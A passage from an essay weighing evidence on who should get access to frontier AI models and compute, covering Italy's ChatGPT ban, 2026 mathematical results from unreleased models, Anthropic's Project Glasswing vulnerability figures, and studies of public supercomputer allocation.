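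To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how wide an area samples of papers covered. Samples of AI papers covered an area 4.63% smaller than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that researchers were working on the same popular problem without building on one another's results. AI use was concentrated in subjects with plentiful data.

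The threefold difference in output is a poor measure of how much AI increases a scientist's productivity. Hao and colleagues count anyone with at least one AI paper as a user, so someone who has written 50 papers has had ten times as many chances to qualify as someone who has written five. AI users still had an advantage when they were compared with scientists who had similar early careers, but that comparison only partly corrects for the unequal chances.

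The finding on topics is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers, which made up only 0.75% of the total, with other papers. Such a small group can cover fewer topics without narrowing science as a whole, unless it draws people away from other subjects. Most of the evidence is about earlier kinds of AI, although preliminary results for language models are similar.

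In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) used the full text of 2.5 million papers from across science, dated 2015 to 2025, to measure how much terminology two randomly chosen papers shared. In physics and mathematics, the overlap hardly changed. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since well before ChatGPT, and if anything the trend has slowed a little since 2021. Biomedical papers seemed to converge sharply after 2022, but most of this convergence disappeared once the researchers removed standard passages about licences, data and authors' contributions.

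An average over all papers could miss a change in a minority, and Bekkerman and colleagues have no comparison group without AI. Still, if language models had already pushed scientists in general towards the same few topics, a sample this large should show some sign of it. The number of papers did grow faster in computer science and physics after 2022. A similar jump in biomedical papers was probably a recovery from the pandemic.

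AI may have broadened what scientists read. Microsoft added an AI chat feature to Bing in February 2023, and Kusumegi and colleagues compared the arXiv papers people reached through Bing with those they reached through Google. After the feature was added, visits from Bing to book-length works rose by 26% relative to visits from Google, and Bing users also moved towards newer and less-cited papers. Authors who adopted AI changed their reference lists in the same direction. This does not contradict Hao and colleagues, because scientists can read more widely while still working on popular problems.

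AI's effect on which topics researchers study may also depend on whether a tool needs data or supplies them. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used AI methods mostly where data were already plentiful. AlphaFold supplied missing data, and Hill and Stein found that research moved towards proteins scientists had neglected.

### When a country loses access

A national ban comes closer to testing the effect of access, because it takes a tool away from people whether or not they find it useful. On 31 March 2023 Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service blocked all Italian internet addresses until regulators allowed it back on 28 April. According to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, the ban came without warning and was unrelated to ChatGPT's effect on anyone's work. People in neighbouring countries kept their access, so they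 can serve as a comparison group.

The results for programmers are hard to reconcile. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* tracked more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries during Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, suggest that many Italians got around the block.

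The same researchers later studied 36,000 GitHub users in *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI*. This time, the work of less experienced Italians increased in quantity and quality during the ban, possibly because ChatGPT's mistakes were hard for beginners to spot and fix. Experienced programmers' total output did not change systematically, although they completed slightly fewer routine tasks. The early fall of 50% may therefore have been mostly due to the disruption of losing a tool in the middle of a task and spending time looking for a replacement.

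Evidence from finance is more consistent with a loss of output during Italy's ban on ChatGPT. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the Italians' reports showed fewer signs of AI writing, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts. Because both groups followed the same companies, business news is unlikely to explain the difference.

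Italy's ban lasted four weeks, which is enough time to write code or publish a forecast but seldom enough to start a firm or finish a research project. It also removed only one service, which was far weaker then than it is today. Studies of the ban compare a country where everyone may use a tool with one where nobody may, whereas the debate over access is usually about whether to limit it to a few users. A country that licensed only a few users might lose little, or it might lose nearly as much as Italy did.

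Countries where ChatGPT has been officially unavailable for years would allow a longer comparison, but a prohibition doesn't reliably show who uses the service. According to the title of a 2024 paper by Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, cited by Kusumegi and colleagues, ChatGPT "is used more for science in countries where it is prohibited". If that is right, comparing scientists by national rules could make access look useless or even harmful, because many of those counted as lacking access would be using it. These countries also differ from others in many other ways, such as having their own AI services.

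### The materials study that MIT disavowed

A widely cited 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, seemed to provide the missing test. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 scientists in random order. That would have allowed a direct comparison between scientists who had the tool and those still waiting for it.

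In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data in "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper's removal from public sites. The paper had reported that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovation. It had also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, and that 82% of the scientists became less satisfied with their work.

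All of those figures therefore lost their support, as did the paper's explanation that AI gives an advantage to scientists with the judgement to pick out its good suggestions. The explanation could still be true. Yu found in separate data that highly cited scientists used AlphaFold 2 more successfully, but every laboratory received that tool at once.

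## What models kept to a few users have produced

No study has replaced the one MIT disavowed, but AI companies regularly create the situation it described by using their best models themselves, or sharing them with chosen partners, before selling them. In 2026, people with this early access solved a series of well-known problems in mathematics and computer science and found thousands of flaws in widely used software.

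These results are the best argument for concentrated access. The owner of a new model can use it before it is ready for the public, including for the owner's AI research, and can spend millions of dollars on one problem. If the model could help criminals break into computers, the owner can give it first to the people who fix software.

### An algorithm nobody had asked for

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps respectively, and nobody had improved on them by much in decades of trying. Many computer scientists came to assume that nobody could, and used that assumption to argue that other problems were also hard.

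*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both assumptions with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. Even ignoring overheads, the first saves less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers, so the result matters to theorists but not yet to programmers.

An unreleased Anthropic model found the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic designs that rely on a related problem being hard, and the model showed that the problem was easier than people thought. It produced 16 million tokens in that session, with no human input. In September Anthropic showed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement, offered to pay them and gave them access to the public version of Claude. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm, worked out further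 consequences and wrote a paper that other people could follow.

The two academics had already tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. That a model succeeded where leading specialists had failed is good evidence for putting it to work early. But the discovery also depended on what one employee happened to ask, which is a reason to let more people use the model. It relied on open science too. The algorithm modifies one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and it led to faster methods for many other problems because years of published proofs had linked those problems together.

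### What millions of dollars bought

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is a better example of heavy spending. Whether solutions to these equations can break down was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to an OpenAI account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, agents running an internal model resolved the question on 5 September 2026, about 88 hours after the first agent started. They used about 130 billion output tokens on this problem and about 300 billion on all the problems they attempted. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

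That price is $50 per million tokens, so the Navier–Stokes work would have cost about $6.5 million and the 3SUM session about $800. Anthropic describes work on the Riemann zeta function that falls near the low end of that range. A staff member who is not a mathematician told an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. After a second prompt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found a new bound on the function's zeros. The two sessions used 31 million tokens, which would cost about $1,550 at the same price.

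These sums are rough, because the internal models may cost more to run and the figures leave out training, input tokens and any failed sessions the companies didn't report. Even so, few outsiders could have paid for the Navier–Stokes attempt, while almost any university department could have afforded the 3SUM session if it had been allowed to use the model.

OpenAI was also not the only group working on Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had just solved a related problem about the Euler equations with the help of language models. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about their progress and turned to the same method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins and said the company's model had solved the Euler problem independently and in a different way. The method used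 on Navier–Stokes came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Whoever is right, another group was working towards the same result, so OpenAI's money may only have brought the proof forward.

### Outsiders with a private model and with a public one

In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. The theorem implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary one. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system ran on a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, after whom the conjecture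 is partly named, wrote that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had read through the proof and understood it.

Later in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the cheapest way to connect every point in a network. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices, a combination researchers had sought for decades. The three used GPT-6.2 Astra, which anyone can pay to use. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

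| Result | Who could use the model | Who chose the problem | What people outside the AI company added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Anthropic's staff | An Anthropic employee, who had asked about something else | Two academics simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI | Mathematicians had already developed the method |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | Anthropic and those it chose | Apparently the start-up | The start-up built the research system, and experts checked the proof |
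| Minimum spanning trees | Any paying customer | Three academics | The academics verified, simplified and clarified the algorithm |

The people in the last row did much the same work as Alman and Vassilevska Williams, but they didn't have to wait for a company to show them something. They picked a question from their own field and could publish when they liked. Their paper shows that outsiders can get results of this standard from a model sold to the public, but not that they get more of them than a company would, since nobody knows how many other academics tried GPT-6.2 Astra on old problems without success.

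### Giving defenders a head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Anthropic offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of selling it. The announcement, quoted in Security Affairs, argued that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and that many companies would soon have similar models. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 partners took part at first and found more than 10,000 flaws within two months. Anthropic widened the programme in June. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) reports that it reorganised access into three tiers in October.

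The partners mostly search their own software, and outsiders can't count the flaws they fix. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that flaws Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix in their own products never appear in the public figures. Those figures cover Anthropic's own search of open-source software. Anthropic reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after each project. The table gives the count from Anthropic (2026) as of 2 November.

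| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| A maintainer received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainer responded | 3,635 |
| The maintainer released a fix | 629 |

The 5,087 reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, without a check by an outside firm.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, counts 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, far fewer than Anthropic's count of 629. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Anthropic's count also includes fixes by maintainers who never answered the bug report. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, as Cornelißen notes, but its figures match the ledger.

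Both the total and the trend depend on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes between early September and early November and called the result damning. VulnCheck's own September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), reported 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard, and that figure rose by 208 over the same two months. The dashboard had shown 97 in May, according to figures copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Maintainers are still patching flaws, but they are far behind, as the models flagged nearly 12,000 more in those two months.

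### Why so few flaws get fixed

Anthropic's models found possible flaws much faster than people could check them. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by October the models had found more than 29,000 candidates, and people had reviewed about 6,000. The service lets maintainers request scans of their own projects. That should suit people who know the code well, but it also makes them responsible for checking the results.

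Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Stenberg had analysed 34 of them, rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor flaws. Outside firms confirmed a much larger share of reviewed findings, 94.2%, but curl was an unusually hard test because programmers had already searched it with several AI tools. The firms' figure is also generous, because it includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer doesn't plan to fix. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

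AI can write fixes too, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under varied conditions. The models seldom closed every route of attack while keeping the program's behavior the same. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

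Giving Mythos Preview to more people looking for flaws would therefore have done little for open-source security by itself. It might have slowed repairs by sending more reports to the same few maintainers. Giving maintainers more access would be more useful, especially if they were also paid for their time. A similar limit applied to AlphaFold's free protein structures in drug research.

### How long the head start lasted

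The value of early access for defenders depends on how soon attackers get a comparable model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured the ability to write exploits. It estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. By those estimates, Anthropic led OpenAI by four or five months.

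Other people saw a smaller lead or none. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, May 2026) reported that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security version of OpenAI's model, was just as powerful. The security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the idea that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). Epoch AI thinks part of the disagreement arose because some testers used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and several tests were too easy to separate the best models.

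Epoch AI's view on finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, is close to Schneier's. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Mythos Preview improved more clearly by raising fewer false alarms, which saves human time, the resource in shortest supply.

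A lead of four or five months is short compared with the time repairs take. Nearly seven months after the programme began, maintainers had released fixes for about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. The percentage is low partly because many reports were recent, but searching for flaws still took up much of the head start. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic accepts that such leads are shrinking. From January 2027 the company will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws.

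VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly registered flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attacks would also be rare if defenders had fixed the important flaws in time. We can't tell which explanation is right without a comparison to similar software that got no early help.

### Nineteen days without two models

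Governments can also restrict access. An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, presumably Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had launched three days earlier. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

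Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what users lost in those 19 days. Economists could try the approach they used for Italy's ChatGPT ban and compare programmers who had switched to the withdrawn models with similar programmers who used a rival's. They would probably find little difference, even if frontier models are valuable, because people had only three days to build work around the new models and could return to older ones at once. The limited release of GPT-5.6 might be more informative, if OpenAI disclosed who got it first.

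### What a fair comparison would need

A list of successes shows what a model's owner can do with it, but the choice between narrow and wide access depends on what other people would have done with it. Suppose a company proves a theorem in June with a private model and releases the model in September, and that some outsider would have found the proof after a month of using it. If the company had released the model in June, the theorem would have been proved in July, so keeping the model private brought this one proof forward by a month. But outsiders lost three months of everything else they would have done with the model, and there is no record of that lost work.

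Some evidence suggests that exclusive results would have come anyway. When an AI disproved an 87-year-old conjecture in July 2026, an OpenAI researcher said an internal version of its Codex model had found essentially the same thing, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. More than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's ledger (1,654 of 7,349) are duplicates. Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own findings, but VulnCheck attributes the growth in duplicates to other people finding the flaws first. The OpenAI result is weaker evidence about wide access than the duplicates are, because it also came from a private model.

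A company could test directly whether outsiders given its model would reach the results it has reached privately. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each software flaw before revealing the details, so that people can later verify what it knew and when. It could do the same for unpublished theorems, then release the model and count how many of those theorems outsiders prove in the next few months. It would also have to list the problems its model failed to solve, or the comparison would be biased in the company's favor.

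Finding out what outsiders would do with problems the company never thought of requires giving them the model. A lottery among qualified applicants would show how much access helps the winners, if all applicants named their problems in advance. It wouldn't show whether a whole field does better when everyone has the model, because the losers can read the winners' papers and the winners may all chase the same question. To test that, a company could open a model early to everyone in some randomly chosen fields and to only a few people in others, then compare total output. Project Glasswing could run a similar test on software by choosing at random which projects get early scans and spending the same amount on a public model for some of the rest. Comparing the projects' later repairs and break-ins would then separate the benefit of the restricted model from the benefit of the money.

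## What more computing power does for researchers who lack it

Some of the results in the last section relied on paid computing, and most university scientists have little money for it. Economists have measured how extra computing power affects scientists in fields that depend on heavy calculation, such as physics and chemistry. The evidence on AI research is more mixed and comes mostly from surveys and counts of papers.

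### The compute divide

The worry that academics are falling behind in AI for lack of compute owes much to a 2020 paper by Ahmed and Wahed on the "compute divide". Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, summarise its claim that since deep learning took off in 2012, elite universities have crowded less prestigious ones out of the top AI conferences, partly because they have more compute. But deep learning also made large datasets and a small group of experts more valuable, and elite universities probably had more of both, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the change was due to compute. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* still cites the paper, and adds that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to check what companies claim about frontier systems.

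The gap in resources is large. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), Allen and Taufer report that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from universities. They also cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 229 language researchers reported how many GPUs they could use, and fifteen of them accounted for 86% of the total, although some of those fifteen may have been counting the same shared machines.

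These figures don't show how much research the researchers with fewer chips would have done if they had had more chips. The best evidence on that comes from other sciences.

### How XSEDE rationed supercomputers

From 2009 to 2022 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid $257 million for XSEDE, a programme that shared supercomputers with scientists across the country. It helped physicists analyse the data in which they first detected gravitational waves, and materials research was its most common field. Boudou and McKeon studied 711 of its projects from 2015 to 2022. Their October 2024 draft reports that 10% more compute led to 15% more papers.

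Each quarter, the committee that judged what projects needed made its recommendations without knowing how much time was available. When these exceeded the supply, staff cut them with this formula:

Award = (1 − G) × (Rₙ + F × Rₒ) × size factor

Rₙ is the part of the recommended time that supports NSF-funded work, and Rₒ is the rest. F gives NSF-funded work priority, G is the cut that makes the total fit the supply, and the size factor protects small projects. If G is 0.2, F is 0.75 and the size factor is ignored, a project that needs a million hours gets 800,000 when the NSF funds all of its research and 600,000 when the NSF funds none.

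Boudou and McKeon compare projects in the same field that began in the same year, and adjust for the computing time recommended for each project and the share of NSF funding. The remaining differences in time received depend largely on how much time other people needed that quarter. Projects received 90% of their recommended time on average, but a tenth received 59% or less.

### Is a 15% gain plausible?

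A 10% increase in compute is unlikely to bring 15% more papers, because scientists presumably run their most valuable calculations first, so each extra hour of computing should add less than the one before.

The draft's own regression gives a smaller effect than the published 15%. Its main coefficient, 0.902, is the difference in the logarithm of the number of papers between a project that receives nothing and one that receives everything it needs. That multiplies the number of papers by e^0.902, or 2.46, a rise of 146%. The published 15% seems to be a tenth of this rise. But effects on a logarithm compound, so raising the share of its needs that a project receives by ten percentage points increases the number of papers by e^0.0902 − 1, or about 9%, with a margin of error from 4% to 15%. Several other figures in the draft have similar problems.

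| Effect of receiving ten more percentage points of the compute a project needs | As the draft states it | As its regressions imply |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 15% more | 9% more |
| How often other XSEDE scientists study the same topics | 5% less | 7% less |
| Topics of the paper with the newest ones | 4 years newer | 0.4 years newer |
| Citations | Fewer | No clear change on average; 6% fewer for the least-cited paper |

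An appendix directly estimates the effect of 10% more compute, which is not quite the same as ten percentage points of need. The coefficient implies 6% more papers, or about 0.4 more for an average project, which produced 6.4.

Even by this smaller estimate, halving a project's compute would reduce the number of papers it produces by about a third. Yet among projects that received the same share of the compute they needed, those twice as large produced only about 21% more papers. Both can be true if a shortage stops scientists from running the last few simulations that a paper requires.

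The formula rules out the most obvious bias, that better scientists get more computing time. The share a project received was unrelated to its leader's seniority, university, earlier papers or citations. But one remaining bias arises because Boudou and McKeon combine each project's first award with its later renewals. After new machines arrived in 2021, almost every project received all the computing time recommended for it, so projects that lasted until then had both a higher overall share and more time to publish. Adjusting for the total computing time recommended removes only part of this problem.

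The count also includes only papers that credit XSEDE. A scientist who received too little computing time and finished a paper on another computer might not mention the programme, which would make the shortage look more harmful than it was. The sample also leaves out 230 projects for which Boudou and McKeon found no papers. They found no sign that these projects had received smaller shares, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule that out.

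The more papers a project produces, the fewer citations its least-cited paper tends to have, and the newer its newest topic tends to be, just as the lowest of ten dice rolls tends to be lower than the lowest of five. This may explain much of the apparent fall in citations and the move to newer topics. It doesn't explain why the average paper moved to less common topics. That shift is the strongest evidence that extra compute changed what scientists studied.

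### When universities got their first computers

XSEDE users already had some computing power, but Aldighieri and Malpassi examine the arrival of digital computers at universities that had none. A UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million in 1951, about $15 million in today's money, so when a university got its first machine often depended on a donor or a special grant. New York University got its UNIVAC in 1952 through a venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, and the manufacturer donated the same model to the University of Chicago in 1958. Scientists could rarely use a machine on another campus, and the last of the 184 universities in the study got its own in 1969.

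Universities that bought computers early may have been growing faster anyway, so Aldighieri and Malpassi add a third comparison to the usual difference-in-differences. They compare subjects in which an unusually large share of papers from 1940 to 1944 mentioned calculation by hand or by mechanical device with other subjects. For example, if papers grew by 50% in these subjects and 30% in others at universities with a new computer, but by 15% and 10% at universities still waiting for one, the gaps would be 20 and 5 percentage points. The computer may explain the 15-point difference between those gaps. This method cancels out growth shared by every subject at a university and growth in a subject across the whole country.

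Ten years after the first computer arrived, calculation-heavy subjects in the physical sciences had gained about 15% more papers and 22% more citations per paper, relative to other physical sciences. In the social sciences, the gains were 10% in papers and 32% in citations per paper. Results for the life and health sciences were unclear, partly because reliance on hand calculation in the early 1940s did not predict well which of those subjects later adopted computers.

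Because these figures are relative, they leave out any benefit that all subjects shared. A simpler comparison between universities suggests that computers raised output by 31% in subjects that had relied heavily on calculation and by 17% in those that had relied little on it. This comparison is more easily distorted by other differences between early and late buyers.

Aldighieri and Malpassi argue that computers helped most where scientists had ideas but could not do the calculations. In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson described how to forecast the weather by calculation, but nobody could do it in practice until a team used a digital computer around 1950. Papers that used computers also cited more old work that scientists had long neglected. The average paper drew more citations, when it should have drawn fewer if computers had only made routine papers easier to write.

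The method can't fully separate the effect of a computer from the effect of a broader plan that included buying one. A university that decided to build up physics might have bought a computer and hired physicists at the same time, and the number of authors in calculation-heavy subjects did rise. The ten-year figures also rely on universities that had a computer by about 1958, because by 1969 every university in the sample had one and there were none left without one for comparison.

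### What AI researchers said they lacked

AI researchers seem to be in a different position. Gelles and colleagues at CSET listed about 31,000 American AI researchers and received 410 complete and 123 partial survey responses. Asked about their most significant recent project, 90% said specialised knowledge or talent had been very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people, about a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

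Respondents also abandoned or turned down projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as people in industry, though an hour on an old chip counts the same as one on a new chip. Academics were more likely than people in industry to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

Over the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute, and more than half had turned one down for that reason. Although 90% call talent important, almost any project depends on skilled people, so that figure doesn't show how much one more GPU would help. The people who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough.

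Most of the responses date from June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Gelles and colleagues concluded that work on large foundation models, general-purpose models such as GPT-3 that people adapt to many tasks, did run short of compute, but that this affected only a small minority of researchers. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* that the share of accepted papers about such models at eight leading conferences rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024.

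The relative importance of talent and compute has probably changed too. A researcher who wanted another programmer in 2022 can now use a paid AI model for part of the job, and running that model takes compute. The survey is still good evidence that a shortage of chips was not the main obstacle for most AI researchers in 2022, but it is weak evidence of their priorities today, especially for those who work on large models.

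### The projects that never began

Published papers can make AI research appear to need less hardware than it does. Hao, Huang and colleagues examined 6,517 papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. At the one conference that publishes its rejections, accepted papers used somewhat more compute on average than rejected ones, but the two groups were much alike. Fewer than 17% of all the papers gave the number of GPUs used. The researchers also asked authors about their GPU use. Among those whose answers could be checked against a paper, 46% had used more GPUs than the paper reported, often for experiments they left out.

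Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading language conferences and ranked those that gave enough detail by the power of their hardware. From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth had 84 to 90% of the computing power but only 27 to 32% of the citations. Among papers on the same topic from the same year, ten times the hardware power was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in the citation ranking. The measure doesn't include how long the chips ran, so using eight GPUs for a day counts the same as using them for six months.

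Researchers can be severely short of computing power even if hardware and citations are only weakly linked among published papers. Suppose ten students share a university's four GPUs, and each has a research idea. Six of the ideas need four GPUs and the other four need 400. Only the first six lead to papers, so a study of those papers would find a median of four GPUs and no sign that anyone needed more. One respondent to the CSET survey said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things."

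Aldighieri and Malpassi count everything that each university published in a subject, so their results include work that nobody would have begun without a computer. This may be one reason they find large effects where the studies of AI papers find small ones. Another is that they look at subjects where calculation itself was the obstacle, which it isn't in much AI research. About 49% of the papers that Hao, Huang and colleagues studied were about running finished models and 36% about adapting them, which people can often do on a few chips. Only 13% dealt with the initial training of a model, and these used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

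An academic who wants to train a large model may therefore be in much the same position as a weather forecaster in 1922, while a colleague who tests prompts may hardly notice the shortage. The gap is also widening for academics who want to train large models. Chen and colleagues find that the median hardware in language papers became about 14 times as powerful between 2020 and 2025. Allen and Taufer report that the compute used to train notable models doubles roughly every five months, which would multiply it by about 4,000 in five years. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because training compute also depends on how long the chips run, but that can't explain most of the difference. Whether academics also need that much compute to discover better algorithms is a separate question.

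### Public computing in late 2026

Governments are trying to provide some of the computing power that researchers lack. In the United States, XSEDE's successor, ACCESS, offers researchers allocations ranging from small ones that are approved quickly to large ones that they must compete for. It has served more than 2,000 institutions, but its current NSF award ends in 2027. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which is meant to provide compute for AI work, supported about 900 research teams and educators in the first two and a half years of its pilot. One of those teams, Aldighieri and Malpassi, used computing resources from two AI chip companies.

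In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run NAIRR permanently. Jamison (2026), in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*, reports that UC San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will operate the centre jointly. A month earlier, the NSF launched a $100 million programme of state and regional computing hubs. The programme will support ten hubs at first, according to Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*.

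Split equally, that is $10 million for each hub. That would buy 400 H100s at $25,000 each, leaving nothing for buildings, power or staff. The main Apertus training run would take 400 similar chips more than a year and a half. A hub could still greatly help academics who have four GPUs and need forty, but it couldn't put them on equal terms with companies that use hundreds of thousands of chips or more.

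In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. Each would cost more than €4 billion, hundreds of times as much as an American hub. For university researchers, the total matters less than how much computing time they will get and whether they can use thousands of chips at once, as the researchers who built Apertus did.

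The number of teams a programme serves is a poor measure of its effect, because some would have found compute elsewhere. Boudou and McKeon's study is the closest thing to an evaluation of American public computing, but it covers the older programme and mostly other sciences. NAIRR could support a better evaluation if it kept records of how much compute each applicant needed, how much they received and what happened to those it turned down.

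Public compute also doesn't automatically reach the researchers who have the least. From 2014 to 2023, people at leading research universities used roughly three quarters of the time on the NSF's shared machines, according to Allen and Taufer. Those universities do much of the research that needs supercomputers, so this doesn't prove that the NSF neglected other applicants. But CSET warns that offering more large-scale compute could widen the gap, because the people who already use a lot are the best prepared to use it.

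Getting even free computer time takes work. Applicants to XSEDE had to test their code and justify the hours they requested, and many universities have few staff who can help with this. Allen and Taufer point out that researchers with heavy teaching loads have the least time for applications. Some of them may never apply, and even careful records of who asked for compute and who received it would miss them.

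## How much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from algorithms

An academic team with a few hundred chips could build a leading model if good methods made up for the missing hardware. The history of language models offers some evidence on whether they can, but developers improved their methods and enlarged their training runs at the same time. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) try to separate the effects of the two by comparing 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

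### What the regression separates

Every model in the study has a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Mertens and colleagues adjust the scores so that random guessing earns zero, and then fit this equation:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

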